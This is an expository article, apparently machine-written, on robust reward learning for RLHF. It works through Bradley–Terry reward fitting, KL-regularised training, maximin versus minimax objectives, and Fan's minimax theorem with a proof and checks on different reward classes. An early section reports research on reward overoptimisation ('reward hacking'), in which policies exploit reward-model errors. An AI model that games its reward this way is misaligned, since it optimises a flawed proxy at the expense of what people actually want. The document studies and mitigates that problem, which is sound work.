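# When maximin and minimax agree in robust reward learning

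## The problem: choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Robust reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on human preferences without relying on a single estimate of what people prefer. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers fit a scoring function (the reward model) to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Because the number of comparisons is finite, many scoring functions fit them about equally well. A robust method keeps a set of these functions and looks for the language model whose lowest score across the set is highest, which is a maximin problem. Some practical algorithms solve a minimax problem instead. They find the function under which the best achievable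 score is lowest, and keep the model that scores best under that function. The two problems have the same solution only under certain conditions.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The data consist of N comparisons. Each contains a prompt x, two responses a¹ and a⁰, and a label y, which is 1 if the annotator preferred a¹ and 0 otherwise. A reward r gives a number r(x, a) to every response a to every prompt x. To connect these numbers with human choices, most of the literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

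P(a¹ preferred to a⁰) = σ(r(x, a¹) − r(x, a⁰)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to pick either one. When one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 3, the annotator picks it 95% of the time.

Fitting the reward means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Write Δᵢ for the reward difference r(xᵢ, aᵢ¹) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ⁰) in comparison i. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

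L_D(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(Δᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−Δᵢ) ].

The reward with the lowest loss is the maximum-likelihood reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually build the reward model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and adding a component that outputs one number. They also note two limits of the formula. It assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, and it contains only reward differences, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss.

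### Training a policy against the reward

A policy π is a rule that gives a probability to each response for each prompt; a language model is one. The standard second stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: here it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)), and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Developers pay that price because an unrestrained policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is wrong.

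Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward goes up while the true reward goes down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a synthetic setting where the true reward was available. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human annotators to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimised policies against a small model, the gold score first rose and later declined. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve d(c₁ − c₂ log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model.

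Gao and his co-authors found that a larger KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL distance. It only made training settle sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but it fits the formula, in which the penalty limits how far the policy moves and carries no information about which responses the reward model has misjudged.

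*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in *direct* methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It fitted the same type of curve, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

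Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They derive this law for a stylised model with independent, normally distributed rewards, but it also closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this law, a KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of comparisons brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

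### How thin data produce a spuriously high reward

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with one prompt and three responses. Response A has true reward 1, while B and C have true reward 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. The thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the reward gap between A and B accurately. In the single comparison of A with C, annotators prefer C with probability 0.27, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies for a gap of 1.

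Suppose C wins. The only term of the loss that involves C is then proportional to log(1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(C) − r(A). This term keeps falling as g grows, so the best fit puts C infinitely far above A. A policy trained on the fitted reward picks C, which is worthless. A KL penalty of any fixed weight cannot offset an infinite gap. If the developers cap the rewards at a high maximum, the gap becomes finite, but C still has the highest fitted reward.

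A larger dataset does not necessarily make such accidents harmless, because the additional comparisons may leave the same response thinly covered. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best policy's at every sample size N above one. In the same problem, if the policy is instead chosen after lowering each response's estimated reward according to its uncertainty, the gap shrinks like 1/√N.

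A reward model can be wrong because of sampling noise or because it has picked up the wrong feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the second kind of error, with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and which the starting model produces with probability 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score, so the worst output outranks the best if its spurious score is more than 0.75 higher than the best output's. Because the starting model rarely produces the worst output, the reward still correlates with quality on ordinary samples, and checking those samples would give little warning. Training then moves probability onto the rare output. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) explain more generally, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement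 Learning from Human Feedback*, that the relevant error depends on the policy chosen, because changing the policy changes the responses on which the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Two orders of play

A natural response is to replace the single fitted reward with a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, called the reward class, and assume that the true reward is in 𝓡. Let φ(π, r) be the score of policy π when the reward is r. We can then view the problem as a game in which a player chooses π to maximize the score and an opponent chooses r from 𝓡 to minimize it.

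In the maximin problem the policy player moves first:

max_π min_r φ(π, r).

The opponent sees the policy and picks the reward that is worst for it, so the maximin value is the best score that a policy can guarantee. In the minimax problem the opponent moves first:

min_r max_π φ(π, r).

In the minimax problem, the policy player sees the reward first and then chooses the best policy for it. The minimax value is the lowest score the player can get this way across all the possible rewards.

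Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the maximin value cannot exceed the minimax value. The proof takes two lines. For any policy π′ and any reward r′,

min_r φ(π′, r) ≤ φ(π′, r′) ≤ max_π φ(π, r′).

The left side does not depend on r′ and the right side does not depend on π′, so the inequality still holds when we choose the π′ that maximizes the left side and the r′ that minimizes the right side. The difference between the resulting two values is the duality gap.

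The duality gap can be large. Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, and leave out the data and the KL penalty so that φ is expected reward. The class contains two rewards: (1, 0), which values only the first response, and (0, 1), which values only the second. A policy that gives the first response with probability p scores p under one reward and 1 − p under the other. Its guarantee is the smaller of these numbers, which is highest at p = 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5. If the opponent chooses the reward first, the policy player can always give the valued response and score 1. The minimax value is therefore 1, and the duality gap is 0.5.

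Solving the minimax problem can also lead to a worse policy. Choosing the reward (1, 0) here gives a policy that always gives the first response. If the true reward is (0, 1), that policy scores 0, while the even mixture would have scored 0.5.

Now let the class also contain every weighted average of the two rewards, (w, 1 − w) for w between 0 and 1. The best policy against such a reward scores the larger of w and 1 − w, which the opponent minimizes by choosing w = 0.5. The minimax value drops to 0.5 and now equals the maximin value. Adding the averages doesn't change the maximin value, because a policy never scores lower on an average of the two rewards than on the worse of the two.

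### The objective with data and a KL penalty

In an actual training problem the opponent must not be free to choose any reward at all, because most rewards contradict the comparisons. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, impose a hard limit. They keep only the rewards whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best one, and then solve the maximin problem over that set. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a price in place of the limit: the opponent may choose any reward in the class, but a poor fit to the data adds to the score that the opponent is trying to lower. Their objective is

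φ(π, r) = η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_D(r).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, E_base[r] is the same average for a fixed baseline policy π_base, and the KL divergence is averaged over prompts.

The policy player raises the first term by moving to responses that r favours, and the opponent lowers it by reducing the reward of whatever the policy produces. The KL term restrains only the policy player because it does not depend on r, and the Bradley–Terry loss L_D(r) restrains only the opponent because it does not depend on π. The weight η sets how much reward counts relative to fit. A small η keeps the opponent close to the maximum-likelihood reward, while a large η makes it accept a worse fit in order to lower the policy's reward.

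The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only reward differences. Without it, the opponent could subtract the same amount from every reward, which would lower E_π[r] without changing the loss, and the guaranteed score would mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of reward level. The baseline cancels this shift. The 2023 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao gives an example with a linear reward, equal to θ₁ + θ₂ for the first response and θ₁ for the second. Comparing the two responses gives information about θ₂ but none about θ₁, however many comparisons there are. The first response's own reward therefore remains completely uncertain, but the data determine its reward relative to the second, which is θ₂.

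A baseline helps only if the data cover it. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, and they do so in their experiments. When they restate φ for their proof that the maximin and minimax problems are equivalent, they use π_ref as the baseline instead. In both versions, the subtracted term is linear in r and does not depend on π, so the proof works for either.

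To see the protection at work, put the three responses A, B and C into φ. Set β to 0, let the baseline always answer A, and take η = 0.01. There are 1,001 comparisons, and C has won its only one. For a policy that gives C with probability q, the part of φ that involves C is

0.01 · q · g + log(1 + e^(−g)) / 1001,

where g is again r(C) − r(A). The opponent picks the g that minimises this expression, which satisfies σ(−g) = 10.01 · q. Substituting it back gives a quantity that is largest when 10.01 · q equals one half, that is, at q ≈ 0.05. B receives no probability, since a thousand comparisons hold its reward about one unit below A's. The maximin policy thus answers A about 95% of the time, for a true expected reward of 0.95. The policy that trusts the maximum-likelihood reward always answers C and earns 0. At this solution the opponent's reward puts A and C level, so one lucky comparison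 no longer makes C look better than A.

If C had really been better than A, the same caution would still have kept the policy away from it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet report a case in which such caution hurt performance. They compared methods by the highest gold reward that each reached during training. Standard worst-case optimisation reached 0.79, against 1.20 for PPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with no such safeguard. Their own method, which minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best policy under the same reward, reached 1.43. They took the worst case over all rewards within a fixed distance of the learned one for each prompt. Such a set allows the same error on a response with a thousand comparisons as on a response with one, whereas the loss term in φ penalises the first error much more than the second. The result is therefore weaker evidence against φ than against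 optimising worst-case value in general.

### Why the order matters in practice

The maximin problem expresses the goal but is awkward to solve, because every candidate policy requires its own search for the worst reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step of their algorithm is computationally hard in general. The minimax problem is much easier to work with, because for a fixed reward the KL term gives a closed-form expression for the best policy, leaving only a single minimisation. Liu and colleagues use this minimisation to derive Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), which combines a preference loss with an imitation loss and needs no separate reward model.

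Their bound on how far the trained policy can fall short in true reward, however, is proved for the maximin policy. The proof extends the bound to the policy that RPO aims at only by using a minimax theorem, which gives conditions on the reward class under which the order of play makes no difference. The class with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) doesn't meet those conditions. If a developer trains with the convenient loss on a class that doesn't meet them, the proof doesn't cover the resulting policy.

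## What must hold for the two values to be equal

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for games in which each player randomises over a finite list of options. Liu and colleagues use a more general theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. It suits reward learning because it doesn't require the reward class to be convex or the set of policies to have a notion of convergence.

### Fan's theorem

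Let Π be the set of policies the developer may choose from, and suppose φ(π, r) is finite for every policy π in Π and every reward r in 𝓡. The theorem has four conditions.

- φ is concave-like in the policy. For any policies π₁ and π₂ in Π and any weight α between 0 and 1, Π contains a policy π₃ such that φ(π₃, r) ≥ α · φ(π₁, r) + (1 − α) · φ(π₂, r) for every r in 𝓡.
- φ is convex-like in the reward. For any rewards r₁ and r₂ in 𝓡 and any weight α between 0 and 1, 𝓡 contains a reward r₃ such that φ(π, r₃) ≤ α · φ(π, r₁) + (1 − α) · φ(π, r₂) for every π in Π.
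- 𝓡 is compact. Whenever a family of closed subsets of 𝓡 has no reward in common, some finite number of those subsets already have none in common. (A closed set is one that contains the limits of its members.)
- φ is lower semicontinuous in the reward. For every policy π and every number c, the set of rewards with φ(π, r) ≤ c is closed.

Under these conditions,

sup_π min_r φ(π, r) = min_r sup_π φ(π, r),

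where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no policy's score exceeds.

Concave-likeness allows π₃ to be any policy in Π, provided that the same one works against every reward, whereas ordinary concavity requires π₃ to be the weighted average of π₁ and π₂. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, explain that in a game, the condition means that for any lottery over a player's options, some single option does at least as well, whatever the other player does. Convex-likeness is the same property for the opponent, who wants low scores.

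Lower semicontinuity means that when a sequence of rewards approaches a limit, a policy's score under the limiting reward can be lower than the value its scores were approaching, but not higher. Together with compactness, this ensures that some reward in the class attains each minimum in the equation.

The conditions do not guarantee that any policy attains the supremum, so Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, and Simons, in the survey *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, write "sup" for the policy player. Liu and colleagues write "max". The difference matters when there are infinitely many responses. Suppose that a response of n tokens earns a reward of 1 − 1/n, that response length has no limit, and that there is no KL penalty. Policies can then score arbitrarily close to 1, but none scores 1.

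Liu and colleagues list compactness and convex-likeness as assumptions about the reward class, and state in the proof that φ is continuous in r, which implies lower semicontinuity. Anyone applying the theorem has to check compactness and semicontinuity under the same notion of convergence. Under a looser notion, more sequences converge, so more classes are compact, but semicontinuity is harder to satisfy because there are more limits at which the score could jump upwards.

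### Von Neumann's and Sion's theorems

The best-known form of von Neumann's theorem covers scores that are linear in each player's probabilities. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and a finite list of candidate rewards, it implies that the two values are equal if the policy player may randomise over responses and the opponent may average over rewards. This form doesn't cover φ, because the KL term is not linear in the policy and the Bradley–Terry loss is not linear in the reward. Frenk and colleagues point out that the 1928 paper also treated some non-linear scores. They suggest that later authors overlooked this because von Neumann's book with Oskar Morgenstern contains only the linear case.

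The other theorem that authors often cite is in Maurice Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958). It requires φ to be quasi-concave in the policy, which means that for every reward and every number c, the policies scoring at least c form a convex set. It also requires φ to be quasi-convex in the reward, which means that for every policy and every c, the rewards under which the policy scores at most c form a convex set. Every concave function is quasi-concave, and so is every increasing transformation of one, so the theorem allows many scores that are not concave. But it also requires Π and 𝓡 to be convex sets and φ to be semicontinuous in both the policy and the reward.

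| Theorem | Sets of options | Score | Continuity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1928 (linear case) | Probabilities over finite lists | Linear in each side | Automatic | Automatic |
| Fan, 1953 | Any sets | Concave-like in π, convex-like in r | Lower semicontinuous in r | 𝓡 |
| Sion, 1958 | Convex sets | Quasi-concave in π, quasi-convex in r | Upper semicontinuous in π, lower semicontinuous in r | Either Π or 𝓡 |

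Without the continuity requirement on the policy side, the two values can differ. Sion gives an example in which the players choose numbers p and w between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if p is below ½ and w = 0, or if p is at least ½ and w = 1, and it is 1 otherwise. Both sets are compact and convex, and the score is quasi-concave in p and quasi-convex in w. An opponent who sees p can always force a score of 0, while one who chooses w first can never prevent a score of 1, so the duality gap is 1. The gap arises from the jump at p = ½. When w = 1, the score is 1 for every p below ½ but 0 at ½ itself. Fan's theorem doesn't apply to this game either, because averaging the scores for w = 0 and w = 1 with equal weights gives 0.5 for every p, and no single w keeps the score that low for every p.

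Sion notes that neither pair of conditions implies the other. Fan's theorem is usually more useful for φ. It may still apply when 𝓡 is not convex, whereas Sion's theorem does not. Sion's allowance for quasi-convexity is also of limited use here, because φ is the sum of a reward term and a loss term, and a sum of two quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex.

Simons reports two later results that weaken Fan's algebraic conditions further. Heinz König showed in 1968 that it is enough to find π₃ and r₃ for equal weights, α = ½, and Michael Neumann extended this in 1977 to any one fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1. Someone testing a reward class therefore needs to check only one weight. Another group of theorems, beginning with one by Wu in 1959, replaces convexity with connectedness, which roughly means that certain sets of options don't split into separate pieces.

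### Proof

The maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, so to prove them equal we only need to show that it is not smaller. It is enough to find, for each number v below the minimax value, a policy that scores at least v under every reward in 𝓡. The maximin value is then at least v, and v can be as close to the minimax value as we like.

The two-response example with averaged rewards (w, 1 − w) can accompany the argument. Its minimax value is 0.5, so take v = 0.4.

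Compactness first reduces the problem to a finite number of policies. For each policy π, let B(π) be the set of rewards that hold it to v or less:

B(π) = { r in 𝓡 : φ(π, r) ≤ v }.

Lower semicontinuity makes each of these sets closed. No reward belongs to all of them, because every policy would score at most v under such a reward, and the minimax value would then be at most v. By compactness, there are finitely many policies π₁, …, πₙ whose sets have no reward in common. Therefore, under every reward, at least one of these n policies scores above v.

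In the example, the policy that always gives the first response scores w, and the policy that always gives the second scores 1 − w. The first policy scores at most 0.4 exactly when w ≤ 0.4, and the second exactly when w ≥ 0.6. No reward meets both conditions, so these two policies are enough to show that no single reward keeps every policy's score at or below 0.4.

Convex-likeness then makes it possible to weight the n policies. Each reward r gives a point in n-dimensional space, whose coordinates are the scores of the n policies:

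s(r) = ( φ(π₁, r), …, φ(πₙ, r) ).

Let S be the set of all finite weighted averages of such points, and let Q be the set of points with no coordinate above v. We already know that no s(r) lies in Q. No average in S lies in Q either. For any such average, applying convex-likeness repeatedly gives a reward r in 𝓡 whose point s(r) is no higher than the average in any coordinate. Since s(r) has a coordinate above v, the average has one too.

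S and Q are thus convex sets with no point in common, and a hyperplane separates them. In other words, there are numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, not all zero, such that λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ ≥ λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ for every point s in S and every point q in Q. None of these numbers is negative. If λ₁ were, say, we could move q₁ as far below zero as we liked while staying inside Q, and the right-hand side would grow without limit. Dividing by their sum turns the λ's into weights that add up to 1. Taking q = (v, …, v) then gives

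λ₁ · φ(π₁, r) + … + λₙ · φ(πₙ, r) ≥ v for every r in 𝓡.

In the example, S is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and Q is the region where both coordinates are at most 0.4. Any λ₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies the inequality.

Finally, concave-likeness turns the weighted combination into a single policy. Applying it repeatedly to π₁, …, πₙ gives a policy π* in Π with

φ(π*, r) ≥ λ₁ · φ(π₁, r) + … + λₙ · φ(πₙ, r) ≥ v for every r in 𝓡,

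which completes the proof. In the example, π* gives the first response with probability λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.5 it is the even mixture, which scores 0.5 under every reward.

Borwein and Zhuang (1986), in *On Fan's minimax theorem*, also give a short proof using separation. Fan's own proof adapts an argument of Hellmuth Kneser's and uses no hyperplanes. He showed that if at least one of two policies scores above v under every reward, then a single policy in Π scores above v under every reward, and he used this to reduce any finite list of policies to one. Frenk and Kassay (2005), in *On noncooperative games and minimax theory*, derive Fan's theorem from von Neumann's through a short chain of intermediate results. They remark that finite and compact sets of options are "not really 'far apart'" in this respect, and the first step of the proof above shows why.

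### Checking the policy side of φ

Liu and colleagues let Π contain every stochastic policy that stays within the support of the reference policy, which roughly means it produces only responses the reference policy can produce. If π₁ and π₂ are two such policies, the mixture π₃ = α · π₁ + (1 − α) · π₂ gives each response to a prompt the weighted average of its two probabilities. A developer can implement π₃ by answering each prompt with the first model with probability α and with the second otherwise. π₃ also stays within the support, so Π is convex.

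In the objective with data and a KL penalty, only the expected reward and the KL divergence depend on the policy. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the mixture's expected reward is exactly the weighted average of the other two. The KL divergence is a sum of terms of the form π(a|x) · log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)), each of which is a convex function of π(a|x). The mixture's divergence is therefore no larger than the weighted average of the two divergences, and since φ contains the divergence with a minus sign, the mixture scores at least as well as the average:

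φ(π₃, r) ≥ α · φ(π₁, r) + (1 − α) · φ(π₂, r).

This holds for every r with the same π₃, so φ is concave-like in the policy.

The KL penalty makes mixing strictly better than the condition requires. Suppose there are two responses and the reference policy gives each with probability ½. A policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, whichever response it gives. An even mixture of the two such policies equals the reference policy, so its divergence is zero. Under every reward, the mixture's score exceeds the average of the two policies' scores by about 0.69 · η · β.

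Π needs a correction because the theorem requires φ to be finite, and a policy can stay within the support of the reference policy yet have infinite KL divergence from it. Liu and colleagues treat responses as points in a bounded region of Euclidean space. If the reference policy is uniform over such a region, a policy that always gives one particular response stays within the support but has infinite divergence. The divergence can also be infinite for text of unlimited length. Suppose the reference policy produces n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and another policy does so with probability proportional to 1/n². The logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to n, so for large n the terms of the divergence shrink only like 1/n, and their sum is infinite.

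Restricting Π to policies with finite divergence fixes this. The restricted set still contains the reference policy, and it is still convex because a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences, which are both finite. If the rewards lie between 0 and R_max and β is positive, the restriction changes neither value, because the excluded policies score minus infinity under every reward and so are never the best choice.

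The check covers all stochastic policies with finite divergence, a larger set than one neural network can represent. On the reward side, whether φ is convex-like and the class is compact depends on which class is used.

### What happens when a condition fails

When the reward class is not convex-like, the separation step can fail. If the two-response class contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), its minimax value is 1, so v may be 0.9. The scores of the two policies are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), lies in Q because neither coordinate is above 0.9, so no hyperplane can separate Q from S.

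Restricting the developer to deterministic policies can also make the two values unequal. Suppose all the averaged rewards (w, 1 − w) are still allowed, but the policy must either always give the first response or always give the second. An opponent who sees the first policy chooses w = 0, and one who sees the second chooses w = 1, so neither policy can guarantee more than 0 and the maximin value is 0. The minimax value stays at 0.5, because a deterministic policy is always among the best replies to a known reward. The separating weights still exist, since averaging the two policies' scores equally gives 0.5 under every reward, but neither policy achieves that score under every reward by itself. A language model that always picks its most probable next token is deterministic in this sense, so a guarantee that relies on mixing the two policies does not carry over to a model used that way.

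Without compactness, the two values can differ. Suppose that responses can be arbitrarily long, and let the reward rₙ be 1 for any response of more than n tokens and 0 for any other. The class contains r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, together with all weighted averages of finitely many of them. With no data or KL penalty, φ is expected reward. For any fixed policy, the probability of a response longer than n tokens approaches 0 as n grows, so the opponent can push the policy's score as close to 0 as desired by choosing rₙ with n large enough. The maximin value is therefore 0. If the opponent has to choose first, the policy player can write a response longer than every threshold in the chosen reward, which scores 1. The minimax value is therefore 1, and the duality gap is also 1.

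All stochastic policies are available in this example and the class is convex, so both algebraic conditions hold. The argument fails at the step that reduces the problem to finitely many policies. Let v = 0.9. For each m ≥ 1, a policy that always writes exactly m tokens scores 0 under rₙ whenever n ≥ m, so for any finite list of these policies, some rₙ gives them all a score of 0. More generally, for any finite list of policies, some rₙ gives them all scores of at most 0.9. But no reward in the class keeps the scores of all policies at or below 0.9.

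The class is missing the limit of the sequence. For any response, rₙ assigns 0 once n reaches the response's length, so the rewards converge pointwise to the reward that is zero everywhere. If we add this reward to the class, an opponent who moves first can choose it, and every policy then scores 0. The minimax value falls to 0 and equals the maximin value.

The set of rewards rₙ together with the zero reward is compact if convergence means convergence on each response, but not if we measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference on any response. Under that stricter distance, rₙ stays at distance 1 from the zero reward however large n becomes.

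Lower semicontinuity rules out an artificial way of completing the class in the same example, which would leave the two values unequal. Suppose we add a reward that pays 1 for every response and declare it the limit of the sequence. Every sequence of rewards then has a limit, but each policy's score falls towards 0 along the sequence and jumps to 1 at the declared limit, violating lower semicontinuity. The maximin value is still 0 and the minimax value is still 1.

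### One compact side is enough

Fan's theorem treats the players symmetrically apart from compactness and continuity, and exchanging their roles gives a second version. As Sion's paper states explicitly, it is enough for either set to be compact, provided that φ is semicontinuous on that side. If Π is compact and φ is upper semicontinuous in the policy, meaning that a policy's score can jump up at a limit but not down, then

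max_π inf_r φ(π, r) = inf_r max_π φ(π, r).

Here inf, the infimum, is the largest number that no reward's score goes below. The reward class must still be convex-like, but it need not be compact.

This version covers most practical language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response allow roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses. Because this number is finite, the set of all probability distributions over responses is compact. If the number of prompts is also finite, Π is compact, and φ is continuous in the policy as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The two values then agree for any convex reward class, even one with arbitrarily large rewards.

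A KL penalty can replace a limit on length if the rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy whose divergence exceeds R_max / β scores worse than the reference policy under every reward, so we can discard it without changing either value. The remaining policies lie within a fixed divergence of the reference policy. By a standard result in probability theory, the set of such policies is compact when convergence means that the probability of every event converges, and φ is upper semicontinuous in this sense. A convex-like class of bounded rewards therefore has equal values whether or not the class is compact. The same argument shows that some policy attains the maximin value, so Liu and colleagues are right to write "max" when β is above zero and rewards are bounded.

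The response-length example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose that the reference policy writes more than n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and set β = 0.1. Against rₙ, the best policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is

0.1 · log(1 + (e¹⁰ − 1) / 2ⁿ),

which is about 0.65 for n = 5, 0.31 for n = 10 and 0.002 for n = 20. Long responses become so improbable under the reference policy that moving to them costs more than the reward they earn. The minimax value is now 0, which is also the maximin value, although the zero reward is not in the class.

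Equal values don't ensure that a worst reward exists, however. Consider one prompt with two responses, A and B, and a single comparison, which A won. Let the baseline policy always answer A, leave out the KL penalty, and allow the gap g = r(A) − r(B) to be any number. If a policy answers B with probability q, then

φ = −η · q · g + log(1 + e^(−g)).

When q is above zero, the opponent can make the policy's score arbitrarily low by increasing g. The best policy therefore always answers A, and the maximin value is 0, the infimum of log(1 + e^(−g)). If the opponent moves first and chooses a positive g, the policy player answers A and scores log(1 + e^(−g)), which approaches 0 as g grows. A negative g only helps the policy player. The minimax value is therefore also 0, but no finite g attains it, and adding a KL penalty does not change this. An algorithm that searches for the minimising reward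 would keep increasing the gap between A and B without reaching a solution. If the reward class capped the gap at R_max, the solution would be g = R_max.

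## Testing a reward class for convexity and compactness

If the developer may use any stochastic policy, the policy side of φ meets Fan's conditions for every reward class, so only the reward class can make the maximin and minimax values differ. Convex, compact classes are the easiest to approve. Convexity implies convex-likeness because the reward terms in φ are linear in r and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in r, so for every policy, the value of φ at the average of two rewards is at most the average of its values at each.

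| Reward class | Convex | Compact | Equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards with bounded weights | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed |
| Linear rewards that fit the data within a margin | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed |
| All bounded L-Lipschitz rewards on a compact space | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed |
| Neural networks of one architecture with bounded weights | Generally not | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| A finite list of two or more rewards | No | Yes | Not guaranteed |
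| Rewards implied by a family of language models | Generally not | With bounded weights | Not guaranteed |

### Linear rewards and their confidence sets

A linear reward has the form r(x, a) = θ · h(x, a), where h(x, a) is a list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of their weights. Suppose the features are bounded and the length of θ is at most S. Averaging two such rewards gives the linear reward with the averaged weights, which also have length at most S, so the class is convex. The allowed weights form a closed ball in d dimensions, which is compact, and φ changes continuously with θ, so the class also passes the compactness test.

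A reward model built on a language model belongs to this class if developers train only its last layer and freeze the layers below it. If they also train the lower layers, the features change with the weights and the class is no longer linear.

Robust methods often keep only the weights that fit the comparisons well. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) uses the set of all allowed θ whose total negative log-likelihood is within a margin of the lowest achievable. The margin is

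10d · log(St / 4d + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) · log(1/δ),

where t is one more than the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights at every t simultaneously.

The set of weight vectors in the ball whose loss is within the margin is convex because the loss is convex. If two weight vectors are in the set, the loss of any weighted average of them is at most the same weighted average of their losses, so that average is in the set too. The set is also closed because the loss is continuous, and a closed subset of a compact ball is compact. Restricting the class in this way therefore keeps the maximin and minimax values equal.

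For d = 10, S = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 748 in total, or 0.075 per comparison. The usual large-sample approximation for ten parameters gives a total margin of about 9. Part of the difference comes from requiring a guarantee that holds at every sample size, but the larger margin gives an opponent much more freedom to lower rewards.

Other papers replace the likelihood set with an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, which is easier to compute with. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its ellipsoid by relaxing a likelihood set. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) intersects an ellipsoid with the set of allowed weights, and its construction also works when an increasing function other than σ links rewards to choices. Ellipsoids are convex, but one based on the comparisons alone can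 be unbounded, since the data may contain no information about some combination of weights. Both papers add a regularisation term λ to keep the ellipsoid bounded.

A confidence set limits the opponent's loss, whereas φ penalizes it. For a convex class, the two approaches produce the same policies if the margin and η are matched. Suppose a policy π* and a reward r* are each the best choice against the other under a confidence set. Then r* gives π* the lowest value of any reward within the margin. By Lagrange's method, there is a multiplier μ ≥ 0 such that r* is also the opponent's best choice from the whole class when each unit of loss is penalized by μ. Setting η = 1/μ turns this penalized problem into φ. If μ is 0, the margin does not restrict the opponent, and the matching η is infinite.

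The two approaches can still behave differently when a developer adjusts them. The earlier example of A, B and C, in which C beat A in their only comparison, uses a linear class with one weight per response. With the same baseline and no KL penalty, a total margin of 2 lets the opponent place C as much as 1.85 below A, so the robust policy always answers A. Any margin below log 2, about 0.69, forces the opponent to place C above A, so the policy always answers C. The policy therefore switches abruptly at 0.69. Under φ, the probability of C is the smaller of 1 and 1/(2002η), so it falls gradually as η rises. All of φ's mixed policies correspond to the single margin of 0.69.

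The margin of a confidence set corresponds to a stated probability that the set contains the true reward. The weight η has no such direct interpretation, but φ is easier to optimise because the opponent's loss is unconstrained.

### Lipschitz rewards

A reward is L-Lipschitz if, for any two prompt–response pairs u and v,

|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L · dist(u, v).

The distance could come from an embedding, which represents each text as a point in space. The condition then says that texts with similar embeddings must have similar rewards. Consider the class of all L-Lipschitz rewards with values between 0 and R_max, on a compact space. For convexity, average two of its members with weights α and 1 − α. The average changes between u and v by at most

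α · L · dist(u, v) + (1 − α) · L · dist(u, v) = L · dist(u, v),

and its values stay between 0 and R_max.

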